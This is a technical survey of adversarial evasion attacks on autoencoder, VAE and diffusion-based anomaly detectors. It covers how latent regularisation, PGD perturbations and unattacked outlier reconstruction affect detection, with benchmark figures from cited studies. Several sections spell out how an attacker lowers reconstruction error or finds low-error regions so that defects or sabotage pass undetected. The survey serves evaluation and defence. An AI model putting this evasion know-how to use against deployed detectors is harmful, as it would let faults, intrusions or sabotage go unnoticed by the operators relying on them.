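# Adversarial attacks on autoencoder and generative anomaly detectors, and the effect of latent-space regularisation

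## How anomaly detectors learn what is normal, and how attackers can deceive them

An anomaly detector scores each input by how unlike normal data it is and flags inputs whose scores exceed a threshold. Manufacturers use them to find defective parts, hospitals to pick out unusual scans, and network operators to detect intrusions. In these settings, normal examples are usually plentiful, while anomalies are rare and hard to list in advance. Engineers therefore tend to train the detector on normal data alone and treat a poor fit as a sign of an anomaly.

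Many of these detectors contain an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. The codes lie in the latent space. Designers often regularise this space by adding a training term or constraint that shapes it, such as a penalty on codes far from its centre. Regularisation can make the space smoother and the codes easier to interpret, but its effect on security is less clear. Someone who wants a defective part or a malicious packet to pass can alter the input slightly so that the detector misjudges it. Regularisation might make this harder, because a smooth encoder should respond less to small changes in the input, but it might also make it easier, because packing codes closely together leaves less distance between the codes of normal and anomalous inputs.

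### From an image to a verdict

Suppose that the normal class is the handwritten digit 8, an example that Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, use to illustrate their work. The engineer trains the autoencoder on 8s only. When a new image x arrives, the encoder g turns its pixels into a latent code g(x), and the decoder h turns that code back into an image x̂. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the distance between the two images. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, write it as a mean squared error over the n pixels:

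$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2,\qquad \hat{x}=h(g(x))$$

Training lowers this number for 8s, so the autoencoder should reproduce a new 8 almost unchanged. It should reproduce a 3 less accurately, because the decoder has only learned to produce 8s. In the ideal case, the decoder closes the two open loops on the left of the 3, and the extra strokes produce a large error.

All of this depends on a bottleneck, a code too small to represent every possible image. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* that the size is hard to choose, because if the code is too small, the network reconstructs even normal images poorly, and if it is too large, the network learns to copy whatever it receives. Even with a sensible bottleneck, autoencoders sometimes reconstruct anomalies well without any attack.

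The threshold usually comes from normal data too. *Engineering Attack Vectors and Detecting Anomalies in Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a study of security in 3D printing, sets it at the 95th percentile of the errors on normal validation data, which is 0.0019. At that threshold, about one normal input in twenty is expected to set off a false alarm, and on the test data 5.01% did. The detector caught 96.14% of the attack samples. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. To evade this detector, an attacker must bring an anomaly's error below 0.0019.

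### Scores that do not compare an input with its rebuilt version

A latent score leaves the decoder out and looks only at the code. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance from the codes of the training data. For a code z, with μ and Σ the mean and covariance of the normal codes, it is

$$D_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Normal codes vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the distance uses their covariance to give more weight to steps in directions where they hardly vary. One detector that Graham and colleagues tested adds this distance to the reconstruction error, after dividing each by its standard deviation on validation data. Bouman and Heskes doubt that latent distances are reliable in general, since an anomaly's code can be close to those of normal data.

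Some detectors instead use a generative model that learns a probability density over the data, and flag inputs to which the model assigns a low density, or likelihood. Normalising flows suit this purpose because they consist of invertible steps that turn data into simple Gaussian noise. The density of an input is the density of the corresponding noise, multiplied by a factor for how much the steps stretch or shrink the space around that input. This method can also fail without an attacker. For example, flows trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on.

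### Diffusion reconstruction

Diffusion models bring back the comparison between an input and its reconstruction, but with a different bottleneck. Such a model learns to remove noise from data. To score an input, the detector adds noise to it, lets the model clean it up, and measures how far the result is from the original. In the notation of Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, slightly simplified, the score is

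$$s(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert D(a_t x+b_t\epsilon,\,t)-x\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here D is the denoising network, ε is random noise, and a_t and b_t set how much of the image and how much noise go into the mixture at noise level t. A little noise leaves most of the image intact, but a lot of noise removes nearly all information about the input, so the model produces a new normal-looking sample. The noise level therefore plays the same role as the code size in an autoencoder, and the operator can vary it after training. Graham and colleagues rebuild each input from 100 noise levels and average the standardised errors. This score shares a weakness with an autoencoder's, because a foreign image that is easy to denoise can be rebuilt more accurately than a normal one.

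### The VAE objective and what β changes

An autoencoder that learns only to reconstruct may scatter its codes anywhere. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, gives them a place to be. Its encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every dimension of the code, which together describe a small Gaussian cloud q(z|x). The decoder works from a random draw from that cloud. Training maximises

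$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right]-\beta\,D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

and the original VAE has β = 1. The expectation is high when the decoder can rebuild the input from draws of its code, so it acts as a negative reconstruction error. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the cloud departs from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, which is normally a standard Gaussian.

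For a single dimension, this penalty equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, but if that holds for every input, all inputs have the same distribution and the code carries no information. Moving the mean to 2 while keeping the spread at 1 raises the penalty to 2. Keeping the mean at 0 and narrowing the spread to 0.1 raises it to about 1.8. The encoder therefore incurs a penalty for any way of making one input's code distinguishable from another's, and β sets the weight of that penalty.

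With β below 1, the model prioritises reconstruction and behaves more like an ordinary autoencoder (*Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization*, 2025). *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) explains that with β above 1, the easiest way to lower the penalty is to move the means closer together and widen the distributions around them until they overlap. The decoder then sometimes receives a sample that could have come from either of two inputs. This ambiguity harms reconstruction least when the two inputs are similar, so training gives similar inputs nearby codes.

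They tested this on images of a single blob in varying positions. With β = 1, the VAE spread the blob's two coordinates over four latent dimensions, and in places a tiny step in the code made the blob jump. With β = 150, it used two dimensions and the blob moved smoothly. A high β also makes reconstruction worse. In a separate experiment, they used a simplified model of small shapes and directly set how much information the code could carry. At 3.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the reconstructions showed only the shape's position. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8.

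The smoothness seems to protect detection, but the order in which information disappears looks more worrying. A strongly regularised code keeps the features that matter most for the overall pixel error, which may not include a scratch on a metal part.

There are other ways to regularise a latent space besides the β penalty. An adversarial autoencoder trains a second network to distinguish the encoder's codes from samples of the prior, and trains the encoder until that network can no longer do so. A total-correlation term adds an extra penalty for statistical dependence between the dimensions of the code. A Lipschitz limit caps the largest factor by which the encoder or decoder can stretch the distance between two inputs, known as its Lipschitz constant.

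### What the attacker wants and may do

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained detector misjudges it. It differs from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. An attacker may want an anomaly to pass as normal, which usually requires lowering its anomaly score, or may want to raise the scores of normal inputs until the detector flags them, perhaps to overwhelm the operator with false alarms. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) tests the two attacks separately, as false negative and false positive attacks.

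An attacker sometimes has to raise the reconstruction error instead of lowering it, for example to pass off an AI-generated image as real. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attack detectors that take a low error as evidence that an image is AI-generated.

If any change were allowed, the attacker could trivially succeed by replacing the 3 with a genuine 8, so researchers limit the allowed changes. Usually, no pixel may change by more than some amount ε. Lo and colleagues allow 25/255 on handwritten digits, roughly a tenth of the range from black to white, but only 2/255 on photographs of industrial products. A pixel limit makes little sense in other domains. The attacker in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*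 (2026) can change only the timing between network packets.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model. This is often unrealistic, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains that it is still studied because it tests a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Another option is to build an attack on a substitute model, which often carries over to the target. Demchenko and colleagues found that their altered images transferred between detectors, which they attributed to the detectors' shared reliance on reconstruction.

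*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. NIST treats such attacks as part of the white-box setting. Standard attacks are a much weaker test of a defence, because their designers tuned them against older defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

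Even an adaptive test can mislead if the people running it do not try hard enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the published classifier defences they examined, although the inventors of almost all of them had run adaptive evaluations. A claim that some form of regularisation makes a detector safe deserves the same suspicion until somebody has seriously tried to break that detector.

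### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box experiments use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard test for image classifiers. The attacker chooses a loss L that grows as the attack succeeds; against a detector, this can be the anomaly score with a plus or minus sign. Starting from the original image or a random point close to it, the attack repeats three steps:

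1. Compute the gradient of L, which shows for each pixel whether making it lighter or darker would raise the loss.
2. Move every pixel a small distance α in the direction that raises it.
3. Bring any pixel that has gone beyond the limit back to the limit. This is the projection.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x}L(x^{t})\right)\right)$$

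Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.50, and the attack can change it by at most 0.10 in steps of 0.03. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the pixel goes to 0.53, 0.56 and 0.59. The next step would take it to 0.62, so the projection brings it back to 0.60.

Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The clustering is decent evidence for this in ordinary classifiers, but PGD needs informative gradients to work well. VAEs and diffusion models involve random draws, so a single gradient may be mostly noise, and a careful attacker averages gradients over many draws. Some defences also make gradients useless without making the model any harder to deceive by other means.

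### Measuring the damage with AUROC

The usual measure of a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal input, an interpretation used in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect, and calculating it does not require choosing a threshold.

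Suppose three normal images have errors of 1, 2 and 4, and three anomalies have errors of 3, 6 and 7. The anomaly has the higher error in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If an attacker halves the errors of the anomalies, to 1.5, 3 and 3.5, the anomaly has the higher error in only five pairs, and the AUROC drops to 0.56. If the attacker also doubles the errors of the normal images, to 2, 4 and 8, the number of pairs falls to two and the AUROC to 0.22. This is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing, because the normal image now has the higher error in most pairs.

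This explains why the average AUROC of an undefended autoencoder on handwritten digits fell from 0.964 to 0.051 when Lo and colleagues used PGD to alter both the normal and the anomalous images. A black-box attack on the same detector reduced it to 0.790. Reversing the detector's verdicts would not solve the problem, since an attacker who knew of the reversal would push the scores the other way. Altering both kinds of image is a harsher test than many real situations call for, because a smuggler, for example, controls the suspicious parcel but rarely everyone else's. As Lo and colleagues note, some earlier studies altered only the normal inputs or only the anomalies, and AUROC figures from different attacks are not comparable.

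### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers use "robust" for three different properties, and a model may have one without the others. The first is a stable latent code, which changes little when the input changes little. The second is a stable reconstruction. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021) call a model r-robust to a perturbation if its output is more likely than not to stay within a distance r of its output for the unperturbed input. The third property, the only one defined in terms of anomalies, is correct classification under attack, which means that anomalies still score above the threshold and normal inputs below it.

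A stable reconstruction limits how much an attack can change the anomaly score. If the attacker changes the input by δ and the reconstruction moves by at most r, then by the triangle inequality the distance between input and reconstruction changes by at most ‖δ‖ + r. This limit gives little protection if the anomaly scored only just above the threshold before the attack, and none if it scored below, since the detector had already missed it.

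When β makes the penalty so strong that the encoder outputs the prior for every input, no attack can move the code. The code then carries no information about the input, so the decoder returns much the same average image each time. This model is close to perfect by both measures of stability, but a latent score computed from its code is the same for an 8 and a 3, so its AUROC is 0.5 even without an attack.

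## Anomalies that an autoencoder reconstructs without any attack

A detector that scores reconstruction error assumes that anomalies reconstruct poorly, but its training does not enforce this. Training lowers the error on normal data, and no term in the objective raises it anywhere else. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) describes the problem with three regions of the input space: one that normal data occupy, one that anomalies occupy, and one where the error falls below the threshold. Training expands the low-error region until it covers the normal data, but does not control how much of the anomalous region is also covered.

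An autoencoder can reconstruct some anomalies accurately without any attack, which Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) call outlier reconstruction in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*. A low reconstruction error therefore shows only that the network can rebuild the input. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, advises against treating the error as a calibrated probability of abnormality.

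### Zero error at any distance

The clearest proof is for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most and projects every point onto the flat subspace they span. PCA works like a very simple autoencoder whose code is a point's coordinates in that subspace. Bouman and Heskes, building on a result from 1988, show that PCA perfectly reconstructs every point in the subspace, however far it is from the data.

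If normal data lie on the line segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), PCA with a one-number code learns the direction v = (0.707, 0.707). It encodes a point by taking its dot product with v, and decodes by multiplying v by the code.

The point (100, 100) has the code 141.4, and 141.4 times v is (100, 100), so the reconstruction error is zero. The point (1, 0) has the code 0.707, which decodes to (0.5, 0.5), so its error is √(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.71 (0.25 as a mean squared error). The score measures only distance from the line, so (100, 100) gets the lower score even though it lies about 140 from the nearest normal point and (1, 0) lies only 0.71 away.

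The general proof takes one step. Let the columns of V be the d directions that PCA keeps, at right angles to each other and of length 1, so that VᵀV is the identity matrix I. PCA rebuilds a row vector x as xVVᵀ. Any point in the subspace has the form a = cVᵀ for some code c, and therefore

$$aVV^{\top}=cV^{\top}VV^{\top}=cV^{\top}=a$$

The code c can have any length. By Pythagoras, a is at least as far from each training point as c is from that point's code, so moving c far enough from all the normal codes puts a arbitrarily far from all the normal data.

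A linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder are each a single matrix, has the same flaw. At its optimum, the encoder is VC and the decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ for some invertible matrix C, so their product is VVᵀ. Adding bias terms only recentres the data on their mean.

Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, and most use the ReLU, which passes positive values through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. In the diagonal example, training can give the single ReLU unit a bias large enough to keep it positive for all normal points. The unit is then also positive at (100, 100), so the network reconstructs that point exactly. Far enough in the opposite direction, the unit outputs zero and the error grows, so the ReLU removes the problem only on that side.

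Bouman and Heskes suspect that larger ReLU networks behave similarly. Beyond the edge of the data, there may be no more units to switch on or off, so the whole network would act as one linear map from there outward. They haven't proved this for networks in general, so they ran experiments.

### Experiments on points and digits

The experiments on tabular data used small autoencoders with layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units, trained on 100 points from each of one or two Gaussian clusters, or from a curved band. Maps of the reconstruction error over the plane showed every area where it fell below 0.1. With ReLU units and a single cluster, one such area lay well outside the data, and its error was lower than in much of the area occupied by normal points. The curved band produced even larger areas of low error outside the data, including in a deeper network with layers of 2, 100, 20, 1, 20, 100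 and 2 units.

Sigmoid units, which level off for large positive and negative inputs, did better. Around a single cluster, the low-error area ended roughly where the data did. But they are harder to train in deep networks, so engineers mostly avoid them.

The image experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a convolutional autoencoder with two layers each in the encoder and decoder and a code of only two numbers. The code was small enough that Bouman and Heskes could decode every point on a grid, feed each resulting image back in and record its reconstruction error. After training on 4s, 5s and 7s, they found a code far from those of the training images whose decoded image had an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed normal image. These errors must be sums over the pixels, since a mean could not exceed 1. The decoded image shares strokes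 with the three digits but resembles none of them. A second network, trained on 0s and 1s, produced a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the best-reconstructed normal image.

The size of these gaps should be interpreted with caution. A decoded image is necessarily one that the decoder can produce, while real handwriting contains irregularities that a two-number code cannot represent. A decoded image of a normal 4 might therefore also have a lower error than most real 4s. It is more telling that the image is plainly not a 4, 5 or 7, yet any threshold that flagged it would also flag every normal image.

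Whether the failures appeared depended on the digits and the random seed. Some low-error regions disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. One region at the edge of the 1s contained slanted 1s, which a user would probably want the detector to accept.

### Beyond the data, between clusters and out of familiar parts

The point (100, 100) is a case of extrapolation, where the network continues a pattern past the end of the data. Interpolation produces well-reconstructed anomalies in the gaps inside the data. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a one-number code on two separate clusters in a plane. Because the encoder and decoder are smooth functions, the curve of possible outputs has to cross the space between the clusters. Points near that stretch of the curve had lower reconstruction errors than some normal points. Bouman and Heskes saw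 the same effect with both ReLU and sigmoid units, so choosing a unit that limits extrapolation does not prevent interpolation.

Yoon and colleagues blanked out the upper or lower half of MNIST digits, and also joined the top of one digit to the bottom of another. The resulting images consist of familiar strokes, though they do not lie between normal digits in any simple sense. An autoencoder trained on whole digits separated the half digits from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than guessing, and the joined digits with an AUROC of 0.761. It seems to reconstruct each part separately, regardless of whether the parts belong together.

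Autoencoders can reconstruct whole unfamiliar digits in the same way. When Yoon and colleagues trained on nine of the ten digits and treated the remaining one as the anomaly, the average AUROC was 0.677. For the digit 1 it was 0.131, so the network usually reconstructed the unfamiliar 1s better than the digits it had trained on.

Simplicity probably contributes to that last figure, since a 1 is little more than a line. An anomaly simpler than the normal data is often easier to reconstruct, which physicists call complexity bias. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had an AUROC of 0.175 on house numbers and 0.006 on plain grey squares. The problem also occurs in particle physics. The CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the large detectors at CERN, searched simulated collisions for sprays of particles that might contain dark matter. A standard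 autoencoder failed at this because it reconstructed the anomalous sprays too well.

### Rival explanations

Some researchers attribute the reconstruction of anomalies to an identity shortcut, in which the autoencoder copies its input and so satisfies the training objective perfectly. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) argue in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* that a small enough bottleneck prevents this. If one linear layer compresses D features into a code of d numbers and another expands the code back to D features, copying every input requires the product of the two weight matrices to equal the D × D identity. This gives D² equations in 2Dd unknowns, and they argue that no solution exists if d is below D/2. The condition is stricter than necessary, because the product has rank at most d and so cannot be the identity for any d below D.

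A bottleneck prevents an autoencoder from copying every input, but the network can still copy every point on a subspace or curved surface, including any anomalies that lie there. For example, PCA fitted to data on the diagonal reconstructs (1, 0) incorrectly but (100, 100) perfectly. Bouman and Heskes chose a two-number code for their digits specifically to prevent the network from copying every input. Cai and colleagues accept that a network without this shortcut still reconstructs some abnormal regions.

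They advise making the code just large enough to describe normal data. The table shows how much the code's size matters and how hard this advice is to follow. The first two AUROC columns come from Cai and colleagues, and the last comes from Yoon and colleagues, who held out the digit 9.

| Numbers in the code | Chest X-rays | Brain scans | Held-out 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.865 | 0.546 |
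| 32 | 0.628 | 0.871 | 0.525 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.859 | 0.614 |
| 8 | 0.694 | 0.841 | 0.825 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.708 | 0.748 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.473 | 0.626 |

A bottleneck of four numbers is best for the X-rays, but it gives the brain-scan detector an AUROC 0.16 lower than its own best size does. An engineer who has only normal data cannot draw up such a table, because calculating an AUROC requires anomalies. There is also some disagreement about whether the bottleneck is needed at all. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) argues that Bayesian autoencoders, which it treats as regularised density estimators, can benefit from the extra capacity of a network without one.

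A second explanation is that normal and anomalous inputs share low-level features such as edges and textures. Bouman and Heskes trace this explanation to research on VAEs, and the half digits and joined digits support it. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives much the same explanation and adds that a decoder may be powerful enough to decode some abnormal codes well.

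Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, points instead to weak activations. Wherever the same ReLU units are active, a network computes Ax + b for some matrix A and offset b, so its error satisfies

$$\lVert x-(Ax+b)\rVert\le\lVert I-A\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert+\lVert b\rVert$$

This ceiling is lower for inputs with smaller values. In the extreme case, an all-black image consists entirely of zeros, and a network without offsets reconstructs it perfectly whatever the training data were. The effect matters most when the autoencoder reconstructs the internal features of an image classifier instead of the image, because classifiers tend to respond weakly to unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-100 photographs as normal data and cropped pictures of scenes as anomalies, switching from images to features lowered Zhou's AUROC from 0.700 to 0.075. Dividing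 the error by the size of the original features then raised it to 0.981.

That is strong evidence for features of this kind, but the inequality gives only an upper bound on the error. A large input can have a large error but doesn't have to, and (100, 100) has none. The explanations probably describe different ways that anomalies can fall in the same low-error region, and several may apply to a given detector.

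### Repairs and their costs

Gong and colleagues limit what the decoder can receive with a memory-augmented autoencoder, MemAE, which stores a fixed number of typical normal codes. It compares the code of a new input with each stored code, sets the weights of poor matches to zero, and passes a weighted average of the rest to the decoder. After training on 5s, the network reconstructs a 9 as a 5 of similar shape, which produces a large error.

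The average gains were modest, from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST and from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR-10, when each class in turn was treated as normal. The memory added negligible computing time. The main drawback, raised by both Yoon and colleagues and Bouman and Heskes, is that the autoencoder also alters normal inputs unlike the stored ones. In tests by Cai and colleagues, the memory raised the AUROC on chest X-rays from 0.675 to 0.696 but lowered it on one set of brain scans from 0.826 to 0.639.

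The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues goes after the missing term in the objective. It treats the reconstruction error s(x) as an energy and defines a probability density proportional to exp(−s(x)). A density must add up to 1 over all inputs, so low error in one place has to come at the expense of other places. In practice, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}[s(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{model}}[s(x')]$$

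The second average is taken over inputs that the current network reconstructs well, which a random search finds anew at each training step. If the search finds an anomaly with a low reconstruction error, the next update raises that error. The average AUROC on held-out digits rose from 0.677 to 0.955, and the CIFAR-10 detector's AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.175 to 0.920.

The method doesn't slow down scoring, but it makes training slower because each search takes dozens of steps, and a single step can take as much computation as an ordinary training update. It can also make detection worse when the code is very small. With a code of four numbers, the AUROC for the held-out 9 fell from 0.748 to 0.550. Any low-error region that the search never reaches also stays in place.

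The CMS Collaboration found the training numerically unstable and identified a remaining failure that could cause the autoencoder to reconstruct outliers again. Its version minimises the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set into another, between the training data and the inputs found by the search. Training then became stable, and the detector separated a wide range of simulated signals from ordinary collisions.

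A simpler repair keeps the network and changes the score. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (Denouden, Salay and colleagues, 2018) adds the code's Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction error, as in the detector that Graham and colleagues tested. This would catch (100, 100), because its code of 141.4 is far outside the normal range. For an autoencoder trained on 2s with 64 numbers in the code, the AUROC rose from 0.696 to 0.937. For one trained on 5s with only two numbers, it fell from 0.920 to 0.802, and very long codes also gave worse results in several cases. The method assumes that an anomaly's code lies far from the mean of the normal codes, but an anomaly halfway between two clusters may have a code almost exactly at that mean.

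If a few real anomalies are available, training can use them. Angiulli, Fassetti and Ferragina (2023), in *Reconstruction Error-based Anomaly Detection with Few Outlying Examples*, train the network to reconstruct known anomalies badly, in the hope that it will also reconstruct unknown ones badly. This gives up the main attraction of these detectors, needing only normal data.

### What an attacker gains

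An attacker who finds a low-error region can use any input from it, without having to disguise an existing anomaly with small changes as the gradient attacks on this score do. In the diagonal example, the attacker would not need the model, because two normal records determine the line and every point on it has zero error. If the two coordinates were sensor readings that normally rise and fall together, the detector would miss a fault or sabotage that drove both to a hundred times their usual maximum.

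Finding these regions in a larger network requires a search. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching before relying on a detector, using a grid if the latent code has two dimensions and projected gradient descent if it has more. An attacker with a copy of the model can run the same search. The regions change with the random seed and during training, so one found in a substitute model may not exist in the target, which gives the defender some protection. It also means that finding no such region in one version of a detector is only weak evidence that the next version has none.

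The input must also do what the attacker wants. A scribble that passes for a 4, 5 or 7 does not help someone who needs a particular forged signature to pass. The danger is greater when many different inputs would serve the attacker's purpose, because the attacker can choose one that the detector happens to reconstruct well.

An autoencoder with a high average score can still reconstruct some anomalies well, and an attacker may need only one of these. One of the autoencoders that Denouden and colleagues trained on 0s had an AUROC of 0.979, yet some images of other digits had lower errors than at least 48% of the genuine 0s. A threshold that flagged those images would also reject about half of all normal inputs.

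## Attacks on reconstruction error

An attacker who wants a particular anomaly to go undetected has to alter that input, and can use the gradient of the reconstruction error to find the small changes that lower the error fastest. An attacker can also cause false alarms by following the same gradient upwards from normal inputs.

Lo and colleagues combine the two aims in one loss, which PGD then raises step by step:

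$$L(x)=y\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2$$

The label y is 1 for a normal image and −1 for an anomaly, so raising L increases the errors of normal images and reduces those of anomalies.

Here x is the image as altered so far, not the original. The detector receives only the altered image and compares it with its reconstruction, so the attack has to make the same comparison. The attack was weaker when Lo and colleagues instead measured the distance from the reconstruction to the original image, leaving an AUROC of 0.106 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.051 for the version above.

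### One step on a linear autoencoder

The linear autoencoder trained on points along the diagonal reconstructs (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5). The difference between input and reconstruction is (0.5, −0.5), so the squared error is 0.50.

The gradient of the squared error is twice that difference, (1, −1), so the error grows with the first coordinate and shrinks with the second. An attacker who may change each coordinate by 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from the first and adds 0.1 to the second, which gives (0.9, 0.1). The reconstruction is still (0.5, 0.5), and the squared error is now 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. A detector with a threshold of 0.40 flags the original point but misses the altered one.

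The attack changed neither the code, which stayed at 0.707, nor the reconstruction. This autoencoder is therefore perfectly robust by both measures of stability, but the attack still changed the detector's decision.

The same step in the other direction raises the error of a normal point. Moving the point (0.51, 0.49) away from the diagonal to (0.61, 0.39) raises its squared error from 0.0002 to 0.0242, a factor of 121. The gradient is zero at a point exactly on the diagonal, so an attack on such a point must start from a random point nearby.

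In a deep autoencoder f, the reconstruction usually moves too. If J is the matrix that describes how each output pixel responds to a small change in each input pixel, then

$$\nabla_x\lVert x-f(x)\rVert^2=2\,(I-J)^{\top}(x-f(x))$$

The identity matrix I accounts for moving the input towards its reconstruction, and J accounts for moving the reconstruction towards the input. Regularisation can shrink J but does not affect I. Even if β is so high that the decoder returns the same average image for every input, making J zero, an attacker can lower the error by moving each pixel towards its value in that image.

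### Why many input dimensions help the attacker

If an attack can change each coordinate by at most 0.1, it can move a point in a plane by at most 0.14. An image of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 coordinates, so the same limit allows a move of up to 0.1 × √1,024, or 3.2.

The attacker's gain depends on how the error is spread over the pixels. Suppose a linear autoencoder reconstructs every pixel of an anomaly with an error of 0.15, for a total squared error of 23.0. If the attacker moves each pixel 0.1 towards its reconstructed value, the error per pixel falls to 0.05 and the total to 2.6, a reduction of 89%. If the same initial total is concentrated in 32 pixels, each is off by 0.85, and the same step reduces the total by only 22%, to 17.9. A faint discolouration across a whole metal part should therefore be easier to hide than a bright scratch with the same total error.

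The gradient also lets the attacker coordinate the changes. For a small change, the score moves by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient g_i. Choosing every sign correctly produces a total of

$$\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$$

while random signs mostly cancel and typically produce only

$$\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

If the gradients are all about the same size, the coordinated change is √n times as effective as random noise, which is 32 times for 1,024 pixels. This is a linear approximation, and a real network is nonlinear within the permitted range, but it explains why a detector can tolerate random noise and fail against an attack of the same size.

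### The benchmark on images and video

In their 2021 benchmark, Lo and colleagues attacked an autoencoder on five datasets. Three are image-classification datasets: MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). For these, they treated each of the ten classes in turn as normal and drew anomalies from the other nine, with anomalies making up half of the test images. The other two are MVTec-AD, which contains photographs of 15 kinds of objects and textures, some with defects, and ShanghaiTech, which contains video from 13 scenes. They resized all images and video frames to 32 × 32 pixels.

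Lo and colleagues used several white-box attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single gradient step. They ran PGD and the other iterative attacks for five steps. Five is a small number, but adding more made PGD only slightly stronger, whereas allowing larger changes to each pixel made it much stronger. Another attack changes only the outermost ring of pixels, but by larger amounts.

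The table gives the average AUROC of the undefended autoencoder. The limits apply to FGSM and PGD.

| Dataset | Pixel limit | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Border only | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25/255 | 0.964 | 0.350 | 0.051 | 0.014 | 0.790 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16/255 | 0.892 | 0.469 | 0.088 | 0.112 | 0.562 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.550 | 0.186 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.227 |
| MVTec-AD | 2/255 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.032 | 0.061 | 0.595 |
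| ShanghaiTech | 8/255 | 0.523 | 0.204 | 0.034 | 0.000 | 0.220 |

PGD brings the AUROC below 0.1 on all five, so after the attack a normal image nearly always has a higher reconstruction error than an anomaly. On MNIST, the border attack lowers the AUROC further, although it changes only 124 of the 1,024 pixels. Those pixels are almost always black in the training digits, and the attack may brighten them by up to 160/255. In one example with 2s as the normal class and a higher limit, the autoencoder still captured the shapes of the altered anomalies but no longer produced recognisable 2s from the altered 2s.

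Another attack multiplies each pixel's brightness instead of adding to it, which in principle leaves black pixels black. On MNIST, where it was allowed to change brightness by a factor of at most 1.25, it reduced the AUROC to 0.170.

### Altering only the anomalies

Most of the damage on MNIST comes from altered normal images. Lo and colleagues repeated the PGD attack on normal images alone and on anomalies alone, first against the plain autoencoder and then after adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered by the attack. When only normal data is available, only normal images can be altered for this training, so the autoencoder trains on digits altered to raise their reconstruction error.

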